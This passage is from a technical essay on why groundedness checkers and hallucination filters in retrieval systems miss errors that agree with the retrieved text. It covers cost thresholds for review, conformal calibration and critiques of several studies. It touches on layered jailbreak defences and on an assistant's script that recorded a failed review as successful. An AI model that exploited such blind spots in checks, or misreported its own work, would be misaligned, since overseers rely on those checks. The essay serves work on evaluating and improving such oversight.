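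For the dosing assistant, sampling should catch an invented "400 mg" if the model produces it only occasionally. It should also catch "up to 40 mg" if some samples take the limit from the correct line of the guideline. For the patient on drug B, a groundedness check passes "up to 20 mg". If some samples add "but not with drug B", the longer answer entails the shorter one but not the reverse, so the two fall into separate groups and semantic entropy rises above zero. If every sample leaves out the ban, semantic entropy stays at zero.

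## Errors that agree with the retrieved text

Leaving out the ban on drug B is one of several faults that can make an answer wrong even though the retrieved text supports it. A better checker would catch some of these errors, but others would get past any checker that only compares the answer with the text. We can tell them apart by imagining a perfect groundedness check, which reads every retrieved passage and flags exactly the statements that the passages don't support. One version of this check receives only the passages and the answer, as with NVIDIA's example prompt. The other also receives the question and judges the answer as a reply to it.

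The table applies both versions to six causes of error. All the cases are invented.

| Cause | Worked case | Perfect check, answer alone | Perfect check, with the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| False source | An editor typed "20 mg" in the guideline instead of "2 mg", and the model repeats it | Passes | Passes |
| Superseded source | "Up to 20 mg", when a newer guideline that the search missed sets 10 mg (answer 4) | Passes | Passes |
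| True passage about another case | The doctor asks about slow-release tablets, and the model gives the limit for standard tablets | Passes | Caught if the passage names the type of tablet |
| Merged rules | One passage sets 20 mg for kidney impairment, another halves the usual dose after age 75, and the model gives 10 mg for a patient with both | Passes if the answer is only "10 mg" and some passage contains that dose; otherwise caught | Caught |
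| Omitted exception | "Up to 20 mg" for a patient on drug B (answer 5) | Passes | Caught only if the check also looks for omissions |
| Inference too far | The guideline lowers the dose for moderate impairment, and the model adds that mild impairment needs no reduction | Caught | Caught |

Strictly, a merged rule or an overextended inference stated in full is not a context-consistent error, because no passage supports the whole statement. But each part has support, and many real checkers examine the parts separately.

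### False and outdated sources

A groundedness check treats the retrieved passages as correct, so it can't find errors in them. This is clearest when a model copies from them. In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) point out that a copied sentence is almost guaranteed to be supported and "inherits its source's reliability". In RAGTruth, human annotators marked as unsupported 12.2% of the sentences that models worded themselves, but only 1.9% of the copied ones. If a misprint in a medical guideline gives a dangerous dose, an assistant that copies the line still gets a high groundedness score.

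Pham and colleagues also trained a model to pass such a check, rewarding Qwen3.5-9B for the share of its sentences that a small checker found supported. On ASQA, a set of questions that call for long answers, that share rose from 87.1% to 98.9%, but the answers became less useful. Their average length fell from 74 words to 14, the copied share of their text rose from 38.8% to 72.8%, and their score for containing the expected facts fell from 45.5 to 27.6.

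An outdated source is harder to spot than a misprint because it was once right. The overruled precedent in the Lexis+ AI answer was an error of this kind. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) collected 317 reversals of official guidance in medicine, law, software and platform policy. They first asked a model each question without a document. If it answered correctly, they asked again with one outdated document in the prompt and counted how often the answer became wrong.

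GPT-5.5 lost 74 of the 83 medical answers it had previously got right. Four open models lost between 17% and 91% of theirs, depending on the model and the field, when the prompt told them to follow the document. Without that instruction, a Qwen model lost 37% instead of 75%, and a Llama model lost 30% instead of 66%. Many retrieval systems give a similar instruction because retrieval is meant to make the model use the documents. The four open models followed up-to-date documents in 97% to 100% of trials.

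### True passages about the wrong case

The search can also return a passage that is accurate and current but applies to somebody else. *True, Relevant, and Wrong*, a post by the retrieval software vendor Pinecone, gives the example of an electricity company's chatbot. A customer asks whether a broken toaster qualifies for a replacement. The standard warranty covers failures within 24 months of purchase, but appliances from a separate scheme, Program X, are covered for 12 months from enrolment and must be registered. If the search returns only the standard warranty, the chatbot answers yes and cites that warranty correctly. A customer in Program X then files a claim, and the company rejects it.

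Unlike the doctor who mentioned the kidney impairment, the toaster customer didn't mention the scheme and had no reason to know that it mattered. The company's documents describe both sets of terms, but only its customer database records which terms apply to each customer. The perfect check passes the answer in either version.

When the search returns both policies, the model may blend them. Pinecone's sample answer offers a replacement within 24 months, gives the 12-month rule for Program X a few lines later, and lists both shipping and a voucher without specifying which applies. Each rule has a source, but a customer could not follow the combined procedure. The perfect check would flag a single claim that merged the rules, such as "Program X covers failures within 24 months of enrolment", but it would pass Pinecone's answer because it checks each sentence separately. Finding the fault would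 require checking whether the whole answer settles this customer's question.

A model doesn't always accept the wrong passages, though. Do, Taleka and colleagues (2026), in *IRB*, wrote 1,000 questions from recent Wikipedia articles and the web pages they cite. They compared answers when the top five search results included all the needed pages with answers when at least one was missing. The last column is calculated from their figures.

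| Model | Right: pages found → missing | Wrong: pages found → missing | Declined: pages found → missing | Wrong, as a share of answers attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 82.7% → 55.4% | 15.5% → 18.1% | 1.8% → 26.5% | 16% → 25% |
| GPT-5 mini | 79.4% → 45.3% | 16.6% → 15.4% | 4.0% → 39.3% | 17% → 25% |
| GPT-4.1 | 74.2% → 38.4% | 22.4% → 31.0% | 3.4% → 30.6% | 23% → 45% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 70.2% → 33.3% | 25.7% → 36.6% | 4.1% → 30.1% | 27% → 52% |

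Do and colleagues conclude that correctness fell because frontier models often identify the pages as irrelevant and decline to answer, not because they hallucinate more. That is right for the two GPT-5 models, but GPT-4.1 and Llama-4-Scout also gave 9 to 11 more wrong answers per 100 questions. And because all four models attempted fewer questions, wrong answers made up a larger share of the answers each gave. Some of the difference may come from the questions, since those on which a search engine fails are probably also harder to answer.

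These results seem to conflict with the GPT-5.5 result on outdated medical guidance, probably because the kind of wrong text differed. A model has reason to decline when a page doesn't contain the answer, but an outdated guideline answers the exact question asked and nothing about it looks out of place.

### Omitted exceptions

A groundedness check takes each statement in the answer and looks for it in the passages. To find an omission, a checker has to take each condition in the passages, use the question to decide whether it affects this user, and then look for it in the answer.

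Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, measured how well people and models find omissions, though not in a retrieval system. They took sound written explanations of moral judgments about a picture and a short scenario, and made faulty versions by removing a necessary step, adding a contradiction or inventing a detail. Each of 800 participants read one explanation and said whether it contained an error. Participants caught 69% of the contradictions and 66% of the inventions but only 39% of the omissions, and they wrongly reported errors in 15.5% of the sound explanations.

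Six models showed the same weakness, catching 30% to 68% of omissions, 50% to 88% of inventions and 70% to 94% of contradictions. Repeating the check wouldn't have solved the problem. In a separate test with five attempts per explanation, the checker caught only 42% of the omissions even once.

Changing the instructions had a much larger effect:

| Prompt | Catch rate for omissions | False-alarm rate |
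|---|---|---|
| Generic question about errors | 31% | 20% |
| Prompt that describes the types of error | 79% | 20% |
| Prompt aimed at omissions | 90% | 50% |

Describing the types of error in the prompt more than doubled the catch rate without increasing false alarms, so a low score with a generic prompt is weak evidence of what a model can do. Going from 79% to 90% adds too many false alarms to be worthwhile. If 10 answers in 100 omit something important, the change catches about one more of them and flags 27 more good answers. The 79% figure also calls for some caution, because Park and colleagues describe this prompt as the one behind their main analysis, yet no model in the six-model comparison exceeded 68%. The figures may come from different samples.

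A filter for the dosing assistant has an easier task in one respect, because the checker can find the ban on drug B in the passage. But a real guideline may contain dozens of exceptions, most of them irrelevant to any one patient. A checker prompted to list everything the answer leaves out could flag nearly every short answer. The operator also has to decide what should happen when the doctor doesn't mention any other drugs. Requiring the ban in every answer would protect more patients, but if the assistant adds every exception, doctors may stop reading them.

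### Inferences and polluted context

The guideline in the worked case gives a lower dose for moderate kidney impairment and doesn't mention mild impairment. From this, the model generates the claim that mild impairment needs no reduction. A doctor might well infer the same, but it doesn't follow, since the guideline may omit mild impairment only because nobody has studied these patients. The perfect check flags the claim without needing the question. A real checker that accepts some inferences, such as Bedrock's Standard tier, might pass it.

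Such inferences become more tempting when the context contains text that shouldn't be there. Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, studied a personal assistant that ran about 40 scheduled jobs and sent the results to its owner by chat. Over eight weeks Wu documented 22 failures during which the automated checks reported no problem. Wu classes four of them as fabrications and attributes them to polluted context:

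- A malformed character made a request fail, and a logging fault stored the error messages in place of summarized notes. A model that searched these summaries for themes wrote an analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis", and the assistant sent it as a routine digest. (Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models.)
- The software saved a system alert as an ordinary chat message. Thirty-six minutes later the owner asked about something else, and the model replied with instructions to change a security setting on the computer.
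- A weekly review failed to get a reply from its model. A backup script sent leftover headings as if they were the review, and recorded that the model had worked.
- A model received a list of research papers close to the owner's project. It inferred that the project must have shipped and announced the release of a version number that existed only in an internal log.

Polluted context explains the first two cases well. In the third, the script rather than a model produced the false result. In the fourth, the list of papers was accurate but unlabeled.

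Wu doesn't report running a groundedness check on these messages. A perfect one should have caught the claims about the platform crisis and the announced release, because neither a string of error codes nor a reading list supports them. Such overextended inferences become harder to catch if the system stores them. If the assistant had saved the invented crisis in its notes, a later answer that quoted the note would have been fully grounded in a false source, and the check would have passed it.

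A person reading the messages noticed about 70% of the silent failures, while 4,286 software tests and 827 other checks kept passing during most of them. This comparison overstates the tests' weakness because Wu studied only failures that the tests had missed. The study also covers a single system, whose operators classified the failures themselves. Wu later added a model to review each day's messages. It found a fabrication but also wrongly reported that a text had been cut off.

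### When the inputs are identical

For some of these errors, the trouble is not that checkers read badly. Their input doesn't contain the information that would separate a wrong answer from a right one. The argument has four steps:

1. A checker's verdict depends on what it receives: the question, the context and the answer. If the checker is partly random, the same goes for the probability that it flags the answer.
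2. Two situations can match in all three and still differ in whether the answer is right.
3. The checker therefore flags the answer with the same probability in both.
4. So over any set of such pairs, its catch rate on the wrong answers equals its false-alarm rate on their correct twins.

Answer 4 provides a pair for step 2. Suppose another doctor asked the same question a year earlier, when the guideline was still current. The search returned the same passage and the model wrote the same "up to 20 mg", which was correct then but is now wrong. If the filter checks 100 such pairs and flags 60 of the outdated answers, it will on average flag 60 of the correct ones too. Its AUROC on the pairs is 0.5. A stricter threshold, or a prompt that tells the filter to flag more answers, raises both rates together.

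Two customers can ask about their toasters in the same words on the same day when only one of them belongs to Program X. Two doctors can ask about moderate kidney impairment on the same day, and one of them doesn't mention that their patient takes drug B. In either case, blocking the answer protects one person but withholds a correct reply from the other.

The argument doesn't cover all six causes. A merged rule or an overextended inference leaves a visible gap between the answer and the passages, as does an omitted exception when the question mentions the condition. For a false source, the pair is only hypothetical, because the same line of the same guideline can't be both misprinted and correct. Even so, the text contains no clue to the misprint, so a checker that has only the text can't detect it.

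The equality also holds only within matched pairs. Across different questions, a checker can do better than chance by using signs of risk, such as a document's age. A guideline from 2015 is more likely to be out of date than one from last month. But a filter that relies on age will also block old guidelines that are still in force.

Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, come closest to testing such pairs. They used 48 internet technical standards that had been replaced by later ones. Each question asked which document specified a given subject on a certain date, and the answer cited the old standard. That answer was right if the date fell before the replacement existed and wrong if it fell after. The judges also received the title, date and abstract of both standards, without any sentence announcing the replacement.

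The inputs therefore differed in date, and the newer document was in the prompt. With this information, most judges did well. They passed nearly all the correct answers with early dates, and the best two caught 23 of 24 wrong ones in the subset shown below. The dosing assistant's filter has neither piece of information if the doctor gives no date and the search misses the new guideline.

Shah and colleagues then added a record of which standards were in force, with half of the replacements deleted. Where a replacement was deleted, the record listed the old standard as still in force. The table gives the number of wrong answers caught in those 24 cases.

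| Judge | Both documents, no record | Both documents and incomplete record |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 |

The judges had the same evidence in both columns, but with the record present they approved many answers they had caught without it. A simple lookup in the incomplete record would have caught none of the 24, and Gemini and Gemma did hardly better. Softening the entry to "no replacement recorded", which was true, didn't help. When warned that the record was incomplete, Gemini, GPT-5.5 and Claude again caught most of the answers they had missed with the record present, but the warning also brought back false alarms on old standards that a newer document had amended without replacing. Every amended standard that the judges wrongly flagged had nearly the same title as the newer document, so they may have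 been relying partly on the similarity of the titles.

The samples are small and come from one kind of document, but they show that extra information helps only if it is complete or the judge is suitably skeptical of it.

Dates alone may not be enough either. Ahmed and colleagues took 50 of their reversals and gave four open models the same old document and question, once with a date before the guidance changed and once with a date after. The answers changed only modestly. This is unsurprising, because a document's date doesn't show whether anyone has withdrawn it. When the prompt also included the date the guidance stopped applying, Qwen2.5-72B switched to the right answer in all 50 cases, and Llama-3.1-70B switched in 47 or 50, depending on the format.

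### What the judge already knows

An LLM judge can draw on its training as well as the three texts, so it may have learned the new 10 mg limit and can then flag "up to 20 mg" as an error. The four steps still hold, because the same judge would also have flagged that answer when the 20 mg guideline was current, but it didn't exist then, so that false alarm never happens. Training can therefore help a judge catch errors caused by a public change it has learned about. It doesn't help if both limits are in use today, for example because one hospital has lowered its limit and another has not. Given the same three texts, the judge can't flag the error at the first hospital without also flagging the correct answer at the second.

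The judge's prompt may forbid outside knowledge, as NVIDIA's example does, even when that knowledge would reveal the error. A change may also be too recent to be in the judge's training data. When Ahmed and colleagues tested 12 models without documents, all were nearly perfect on medical reversals from long ago, but on recent ones GPT-4o was 76% accurate and Claude Opus 4.5 was 87% accurate. A newer judge's training data will cover later changes, but some changes will still be too recent for it.

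Models also abandon correct answers when a document contradicts them. GPT-5.5 answered at least 92% of the questions correctly on its own, but it changed most of its medical answers to match an outdated document. In another of Ahmed and colleagues' experiments, some models recognized that a document might be out of date and followed it anyway. These experiments tested models that were writing answers rather than checking them.

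In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) had judges grade answers against a supplied reference answer, which the researchers had sometimes replaced with a false one. They kept only false references that all the judges had identified as incorrect. Some were random, such as a person with no connection to football in a question about a goalkeeper, and others were plausible, such as a different goalkeeper. The table shows how accurately four of the judges followed the false reference on a set of science questions. With the true reference, all four scored at least 92%.

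| Judge | Random false reference | Plausible false reference |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 36.2% | 78.8% |
| GPT-4o | 49.8% | 77.1% |
| Qwen3-30B, with reasoning | 85.2% | 95.7% |
| GPT-5 | 95.3% | 98.1% |

Lee and colleagues treat a low score as a failure because the judge was supposed to follow the reference. Low scores came mainly from judges rejecting answers that matched the false reference. This behaviour would be useful in a filter, because it would catch errors that agree with a false source.

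On this reading, the table supports the objection only for older judges and for errors that are easy to recognize. GPT-4o often overruled a random reference but did so much less when the reference was plausible. GPT-5 almost never overruled the reference. Half of the graded answers matched the false reference, so an accuracy of 98.1% means GPT-5 rejected at most 3.8% of those answers. It had identified these references as incorrect and still approved nearly every answer that agreed with them. A judge allowed to question the reference might do better, but this experiment didn't test that.

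*Task Matters* (2025) also found that GPT-4o tended to favour its own knowledge when it graded answers against a reference, and suggests that this bias could be worse in stronger models. The GPT-5 results suggest the opposite, and they are better evidence because Lee and colleagues measured GPT-5 as a judge, whereas *Task Matters* extrapolates from how GPT-5.2 performed when text in the prompt conflicted with its knowledge.

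The judge's knowledge therefore helps when it covers the fact in question, the instructions allow the judge to flag the error, and the error plainly contradicts what the judge learned. An answer that relies on *Chevron* deference, a widely known US legal doctrine that the Supreme Court ended in 2024, could meet all three conditions. The judge's knowledge probably wouldn't cover a dose that a hospital changed in its own guideline last month. It also wouldn't cover the patient's current medicines or the toaster customer's enrolment, which a judge can only get from the hospital's or the company's records.

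## Setting the threshold and counting what gets through

No filter catches every error, so an operator has to decide how strict to make the filter and estimate how many wrong answers will still reach users. Most checkers catch errors that conflict with the retrieved context far more often than errors that agree with it, so a single catch rate isn't enough for either task.

### Ten thousand answers

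Suppose an assistant gives 10,000 answers and 400 are wrong. Of those, 250 conflict with the retrieved context and 150 agree with it. Suppose also that a checker flags 90% of the wrong answers that conflict with the context, 10% of the wrong answers that agree with it, and 7% of the correct answers.

| | Answers | Flagged | Let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, conflict with the context | 250 | 225 | 25 |
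| Wrong, agree with the context | 150 | 15 | 135 |
| Good | 9,600 | 672 | 8,928 |
| All | 10,000 | 912 | 9,088 |

Overall, the filter catches 240 of the 400 wrong answers, or 60%. There are 24 good answers for every wrong one, so even a 7% false-alarm rate produces 672 false alarms, and only about one flag in four is correct. Of the 9,088 answers that reach users, 160 are wrong, an error rate of 1.76%, compared with 4% without the filter.

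The filter also raised context-consistent errors' share of the wrong answers from 37.5% to 84%, so a better checker of the same kind would achieve little. Even if it caught all 250 conflicts and raised no false alarms, 150 of the remaining 9,750 answers (1.54%) would be wrong.

An operator whose test set contains only conflicts would measure a catch rate of 90% and expect 40 errors to get through, when the actual number would be 160. The assumed mix of errors isn't extreme. In the conversation-memory system that Parchiev and colleagues tested, at least 46% of the wrong answers did not fail a strict measure of faithfulness.

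### Adding a second checker

Now suppose the operator adds a second checker with the same rates, and the system sends an answer only if both checkers pass it. Each checker misses 40% of the wrong answers, so one might expect the pair to miss 40% of 40%, or 16%, which is 64 errors. The correct figure is 124, even if the two checkers' mistakes are independent within each class of answer:

250 × 0.1 × 0.1 + 150 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 2.5 + 121.5 = 124.

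The second checker receives only the wrong answers that the first checker missed, and 135 of those 160 are of the kind that both checkers rarely catch. It therefore catches only 36 of the 160, or 22.5%. Multiplying the checkers' overall miss rates underestimates how many wrong answers get through, because it assumes that the second checker receives a typical mix of them.

*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), which deals with defences against jailbreaks (prompts meant to make a model break its rules), gives an exact formula for two checks. If *m*₁ and *m*₂ are their miss rates and *ρ* is the correlation between their misses, then

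share missed by both = *m*₁*m*₂ + *ρ*√(*m*₁(1 − *m*₁)*m*₂(1 − *m*₂)).

Here 0.31 = 0.16 + 0.24*ρ*, so *ρ* is 0.625. This strong correlation comes entirely from mixing easy and hard errors. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) describes what seems to be a similar effect in a test of seven jailbreak defences. Every measurable pair had correlated misses, and most of the correlation disappeared once the researchers grouped the attacks by difficulty. If the two checkers also share mistakes within a class, as two language models often do, more than 124 errors will get through.

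The second checker also flags 7% of the good answers that the first one passed, raising false alarms from 672 to about 1,297. Adding more checkers of this kind soon becomes pointless, since ten of them would still pass about 52 errors and would flag more than half of the good answers. A different kind of second check that caught half of the context-consistent errors, and nothing else, would leave about 93 errors instead of 124.

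### When a review is worth its cost

The right threshold depends on how much harm an error does. Suppose a person can review any answer before the user sees it. Let *p* be the probability that the answer is wrong, *H* the harm if a wrong answer reaches the user, and *R* the cost of a review. Sending the answer without a review costs *pH* on average. Reviewing it costs *R*, assuming that the reviewer catches the error if there is one. The operator should therefore review the answer when *pH* > *R*, or

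*p* > *R*/*H*.

If a review costs $5, the threshold is a 1% chance of error when an error does $500 of harm, and 0.01% when it does $50,000. This is a version of an old result. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, credits work going back to Chow in 1970 with showing that the best rule for withholding outputs is a threshold on their expected loss.

The rule changes slightly in other set-ups. If the reviewer catches only half of the errors, a review does half as much good and the threshold doubles. If the system withholds the answer and nobody reviews it, the user loses the value *W* when the answer was good. Withholding is then worthwhile when *pH* > (1 − *p*)*W*, or *p* > *W*/(*W* + *H*).

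In the worked example, 26.3% of flagged answers are wrong, so a $5 review of each pays off once an error costs more than $5/0.263, or $19. Of the answers that pass, 1.76% are wrong, so reviewing those too pays off once an error costs more than $284. The checker's verdict is useful only when an error costs between $19 and $284. If an error costs $500, the cheapest policy is to review all 10,000 answers, whether or not the filter flags them.

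The same calculation applies to any proposed change. The second checker flags another 661 answers, 36 of them wrong, so the extra reviews pay off once an error costs more than about $92. An operator who lowers a threshold should look at the error rate among the newly flagged answers. The rate among all flagged answers will usually be higher, because they include the most obvious errors.

A score can in principle be more useful than a yes-or-no verdict because it can separate the passed answers into riskier and safer ones. But the cost rule needs a probability of error, and most checkers don't supply one. A grounding score of 0.99 doesn't mean that the answer has a 1% chance of being wrong. Many scores are also too coarse. *ChainPoll* (Friel and Sanyal, 2023) describes a commercial check that asks a language model several times, typically five, whether an answer contains a hallucination, and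 uses the share of "yes" replies as the score. Five replies allow only six possible scores, so a score of zero can't distinguish an answer with a 2% risk of error from one with a 0.002% risk.

Confidence scores can also be badly wrong. Kotte tested six open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters on eight datasets. Their average confidence was between 74% and 97%, while their error rates ranged from 3% to 80%. A standard measure of the gap between confidence and accuracy was never below about 5 percentage points, which is 500 times the 0.01% threshold. These are small or older models, and most of the tasks had no retrieved documents, but even a large improvement would fall short of the required precision.

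An operator can convert scores into probabilities by counting the errors at each score level, although confirming a rate of 0.01% takes tens of thousands of checked answers. If the checker can't distinguish context-consistent errors from good answers at all, those errors occur in the same proportion at every score level, 150 for every 9,600 good answers. The error rate is then at least 1.54% at every level, however precise the score. If a review costs $5 and an error does more than $325 of harm, every answer is worth reviewing.

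### Conformal calibration

Conformal prediction is a way to set the threshold from a target error rate. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), a textbook, describes it as needing no assumptions about the model and very few about the data. For a filter that should catch 95% of wrong answers, it works like this:

1. Collect answers that people have confirmed to be wrong, say 99 of them.
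2. Run the checker on each one and sort the scores from least to most suspect.
3. Multiply the number of answers plus one by the allowed miss rate. Here 100 × 0.05 = 5, so the threshold is the fifth-lowest score. (If the result isn't a whole number, round it down.)
4. Flag every new answer that scores at or above the threshold.

If the next wrong answer comes from the same source as the first 99, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The filter misses it only if it takes one of the lowest five, so the chance of a miss is 5%, whatever the score measures and however good it is. The argument requires the old and new wrong answers to be *exchangeable*, meaning that they are equally likely to have arrived in any order.

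The guarantee doesn't limit false alarms. Even a checker that scored answers at random would meet it, by flagging about 95% of all answers, right or wrong. In the worked example, catching 95% of errors means catching 380 of the 400, which must include at least 130 of the 150 context-consistent ones. If the checker scores those errors like good answers, it will also flag about 87% of the good answers, or about 8,300.

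The guarantee also holds only on average. A filter could catch 99% of the errors about opening hours and far fewer of the errors about doses, and still reach 95% overall. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) notes that no method can guarantee the rate for every case without further assumptions about the data. Guarantees for groups are possible, and *Response Quality Assessment for Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Conditional Conformal Factuality* (2025) presents a method that provides them across subject areas. A hospital could use such a method to require the same reliability for dosing questions as for administrative ones.

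The guarantee covers only what the annotators labelled as wrong. If they compared each answer with the retrieved passages, they would have labelled errors that agreed with those passages as good. The operator would then have a valid 95% guarantee for the 250 conflicts and none for the other 150 errors.

It is also worth checking that the target is achievable. Kotte gives a minimum for how many answers a system must withhold to bring its error rate down from *e* to a target *t*:

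share withheld ≥ (*e* − *t*) / (1 − *t*).

To cut its error rate from 4% to 1%, the assistant in the example must withhold at least 3.03% of its answers, or 303 out of 10,000. That few is enough only if every withheld answer is wrong. The assumed checker withholds 912 answers and lowers the rate to 1.76%. The flawless groundedness checker can't lower it below 1.54%, so it can't reach the target.

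### "The Semantic Illusion"

In *The Semantic Illusion* (December 2025), Sinha applied conformal calibration to retrieval systems. The paper's checker averages three measures of suspicion: cosine similarity, entailment, and the share of words in the answer that have no similar word in the retrieved passages. Sinha set the threshold to catch 95% of the errors in each test set.

| Test set | Where the errors come from | Catch rate | False-alarm rate |
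|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Answers swapped between questions | 95.8% | 0% |
| WikiBio | Biographies by GPT-3 | 96.5% | 50% |
| RAGTruth | Responses by six models | 94.5% | 88% |
| HaluEval | Answers by ChatGPT | 94.5% | 100% |

The filter met its target on HaluEval only by flagging every good answer. The entailment measure alone did the same, although Sinha reports an AUROC of 0.81 for entailment models. Both results can hold because AUROC averages over all the errors, while a high catch rate depends on the few that are hardest to detect. For example, a checker could score 81% of wrong answers as more suspect than every good answer, and the other 19% as less suspect than every good answer. Its AUROC would be 0.81, but a threshold low enough to catch 95% of the errors would also flag every good answer.

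Sinha compares these results with an LLM judge that had a false-alarm rate of 7% on HaluEval, and concludes that reasoning can solve a task that similarity can't. The evidence for the judge is much weaker than this comparison suggests. The paper has a single author, and the judge assessed only 200 answers. The reported margin of error, 3.4% to 13.7%, corresponds to 7 false alarms among 100 good answers. Sinha calls the judge GPT-4 in the abstract but used the smaller GPT-4o-mini in the experiment, and gives its false-alarm rate as 11% in an appendix.

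The abstract also omits the judge's catch rate, which the results table gives as 67%. Because the judge missed a third of the errors, its 7% false-alarm rate isn't comparable with the 100% rate of a filter that caught about 95%. Sinha estimates that the similarity-based filter would still flag about 78% of good answers if it also caught only 67% of errors. The judge raises far fewer false alarms than that, but it didn't meet the target catch rate, which none of the other methods met while remaining useful. A pair of entailment models came closest, catching 93% of errors and flagging 57% of good answers.

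Another problem is that ChatGPT wrote HaluEval's paired wrong answers on request, although Sinha describes them as real hallucinations paired with correct answers. In *HaluEval*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT a question, a passage and the right answer, and asked it for a wrong answer that sounded plausible. ChatGPT produced two versions and then selected the more convincing one. HaluEval also includes 5,000 ordinary ChatGPT responses, of which human annotators marked 977 as hallucinated, but these have no matching correct answers.

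Errors written on request can differ from good answers in ways unrelated to the facts, such as length. Friel and Sanyal found that the wrong answers in HaluEval's question-answering part were typically 66 characters long, compared with 14 for the right ones. By their figures, a rule that flagged every answer of 25 characters or more would catch 95% of the errors at a false-alarm rate of 10%, without reading the passage. If Sinha used this part, as the pairing suggests, the rule beats every checker in the comparison, and the judge's result doesn't prove that it was checking facts. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) also found that simple measures of length often matched more sophisticated hallucination detectors.

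The RAGTruth result is better evidence against similarity scores because the models made those errors while doing ordinary tasks. It rests on only 65 good answers, but the false-alarm rate is 77% even at the low end of the margin of error. Sinha didn't test the judge on RAGTruth. Răduță and colleagues tested two newer judges there, but their AUROCs don't show the judges' false-alarm rates at a 95% catch rate. Sinha's paper is a good reason not to rely on embeddings alone, but it doesn't establish how much better a judge would be.

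(The term "semantic illusion" has since acquired another meaning. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, use it for a confident error that the model corrects when someone rephrases the question or changes the generation settings.)

### When new questions differ from the calibration data

A conformal guarantee can fail when the new cases differ from those used for calibration. In a retrieval system, this can happen before the model writes anything. In *Towards Dependable Retrieval-Augmented Generation Using Factual Confidence Prediction*, Geissler, Carella and colleagues (2026) used conformal prediction to choose which retrieved passages to keep. This improved answer quality by up to 6% on some datasets, but they warn that the guarantee doesn't hold in general, because whether the samples are exchangeable depends on how the search works.

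*Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests a method that scores each claim in an answer and deletes those below a threshold. For each calibration question, the method finds the lowest threshold at which only factual claims remain, then chooses an overall threshold high enough for the required share of questions. With a target of 90%, at least 90% of new answers should contain no false claim after filtering.

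The tests covered biographies, mathematics problems and questions from a search engine. Chen and colleagues assumed the search had already found a reference text containing or implying the right answer. Their results therefore exclude false and outdated sources, and a guarantee calibrated this way does not cover errors that agree with such a source.

Even with a sufficient reference, the guarantee had a serious weakness, because an empty answer contains no false claims and so counts as factual. At strict targets, the filter often deleted everything. Chen and colleagues recommend also reporting how many answers keep at least one claim and whether the remaining text is enough to answer the question.

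They then violated the assumption of exchangeable data in two ways. When they calibrated on claims written by GPT-4 and tested on answers from other models, the share of fully factual answers could fall below the target, most clearly on mathematics. Some entailment scorers still met the target with one of the models, but only by deleting many more true claims. An operator who switches to a new assistant and keeps the old threshold takes the same risk.

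In the other test, they replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the true claims with plausible false ones written by a language model, and the share of fully factual answers dropped sharply. Adding enough similar false claims to the calibration data restored the guarantee, but many more answers then came out empty. An operator would also have to know in advance how common such claims would be.

Chen and colleagues' comparison of scorers doesn't fit Sinha's conclusion that entailment models are insufficient. On the biographies, a small entailment model that compared each claim with the whole reference did as well as or better than larger language models asked to rate their confidence in the claim, and it used far less computation. The difference probably comes from the task, since Chen and colleagues scored separate claims from long texts, while HaluEval's answers are often a few words that make little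 sense without the question. They also used open models that gave numerical ratings, so the result doesn't show that entailment would beat a strong judge.

Kotte's tests also show that a calibrated threshold can easily fail on new data. When Kotte calibrated a threshold on one dataset and applied it to another, the error rate exceeded the target in 14 of 16 cases. In all 16, the model's error rate before filtering was already above the target. Updating the threshold after each answer didn't prevent these failures, though it helped when the data changed gradually. The updates also require someone to check whether each delivered answer was right, and a hospital may not find out until long after a doctor has acted on the answer.

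## Whether filters do worse where errors cost most

Under the cost rule, an operator should accept a far smaller risk of error for a drug dose than for a shop's opening time, because a wrong dose can put a patient in intensive care, while a wrong opening time wastes a trip to the shop. If filters also caught fewer errors in fields such as medicine and law, they would be weakest where a missed error does the most damage.

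High stakes alone can't make a filter do worse, because the harm an error would do isn't among the filter's inputs. If filters do worse in medicine or law, something else about these fields must make errors harder to catch. *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) lists four difficulties for language models in medicine: the facts change quickly, precision matters, concepts are so closely linked that one small error can lead to others, and the jargon needs specialist interpretation. All four are plausible, but the list doesn't show that they make filters miss more errors.

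For filters, the claim splits into five hypotheses:

1. Specialist facts are rarer in the checker's training data.
2. Wrong answers lie closer to the truth.
3. Rules carry more exceptions, which depend on the patient, the place or the date.
4. Expert labels are scarce and disputed, so developers can't train or test checkers properly.
5. Developers tune thresholds on easier data from other fields.

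A clean test would give the same checker medical and everyday questions of similar length, with equally good passages, and compare catch rates at the same false-alarm rate. Most of the available studies cover only one field, so they can show that one of these causes is real, but not that it is stronger in medicine than elsewhere.

### Errors close to the truth

*MedHallu* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) contains 10,000 test cases built from questions about the abstracts of biomedical papers. For each question, the language model Qwen2.5-14B wrote a wrong answer that was similar in meaning to the true answer and within 10% of its length. Three models then had to pick the true answer from each pair without seeing the abstract. Pandit and colleagues called a wrong answer hard if it fooled all three, medium if it fooled two, and easy if it fooled one.

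They then gave other models single answers to classify. The table shows F1 scores for GPT-4o.

| | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the abstract | 0.844 | 0.758 | 0.625 |
| With the abstract | 0.947 | 0.880 | 0.811 |

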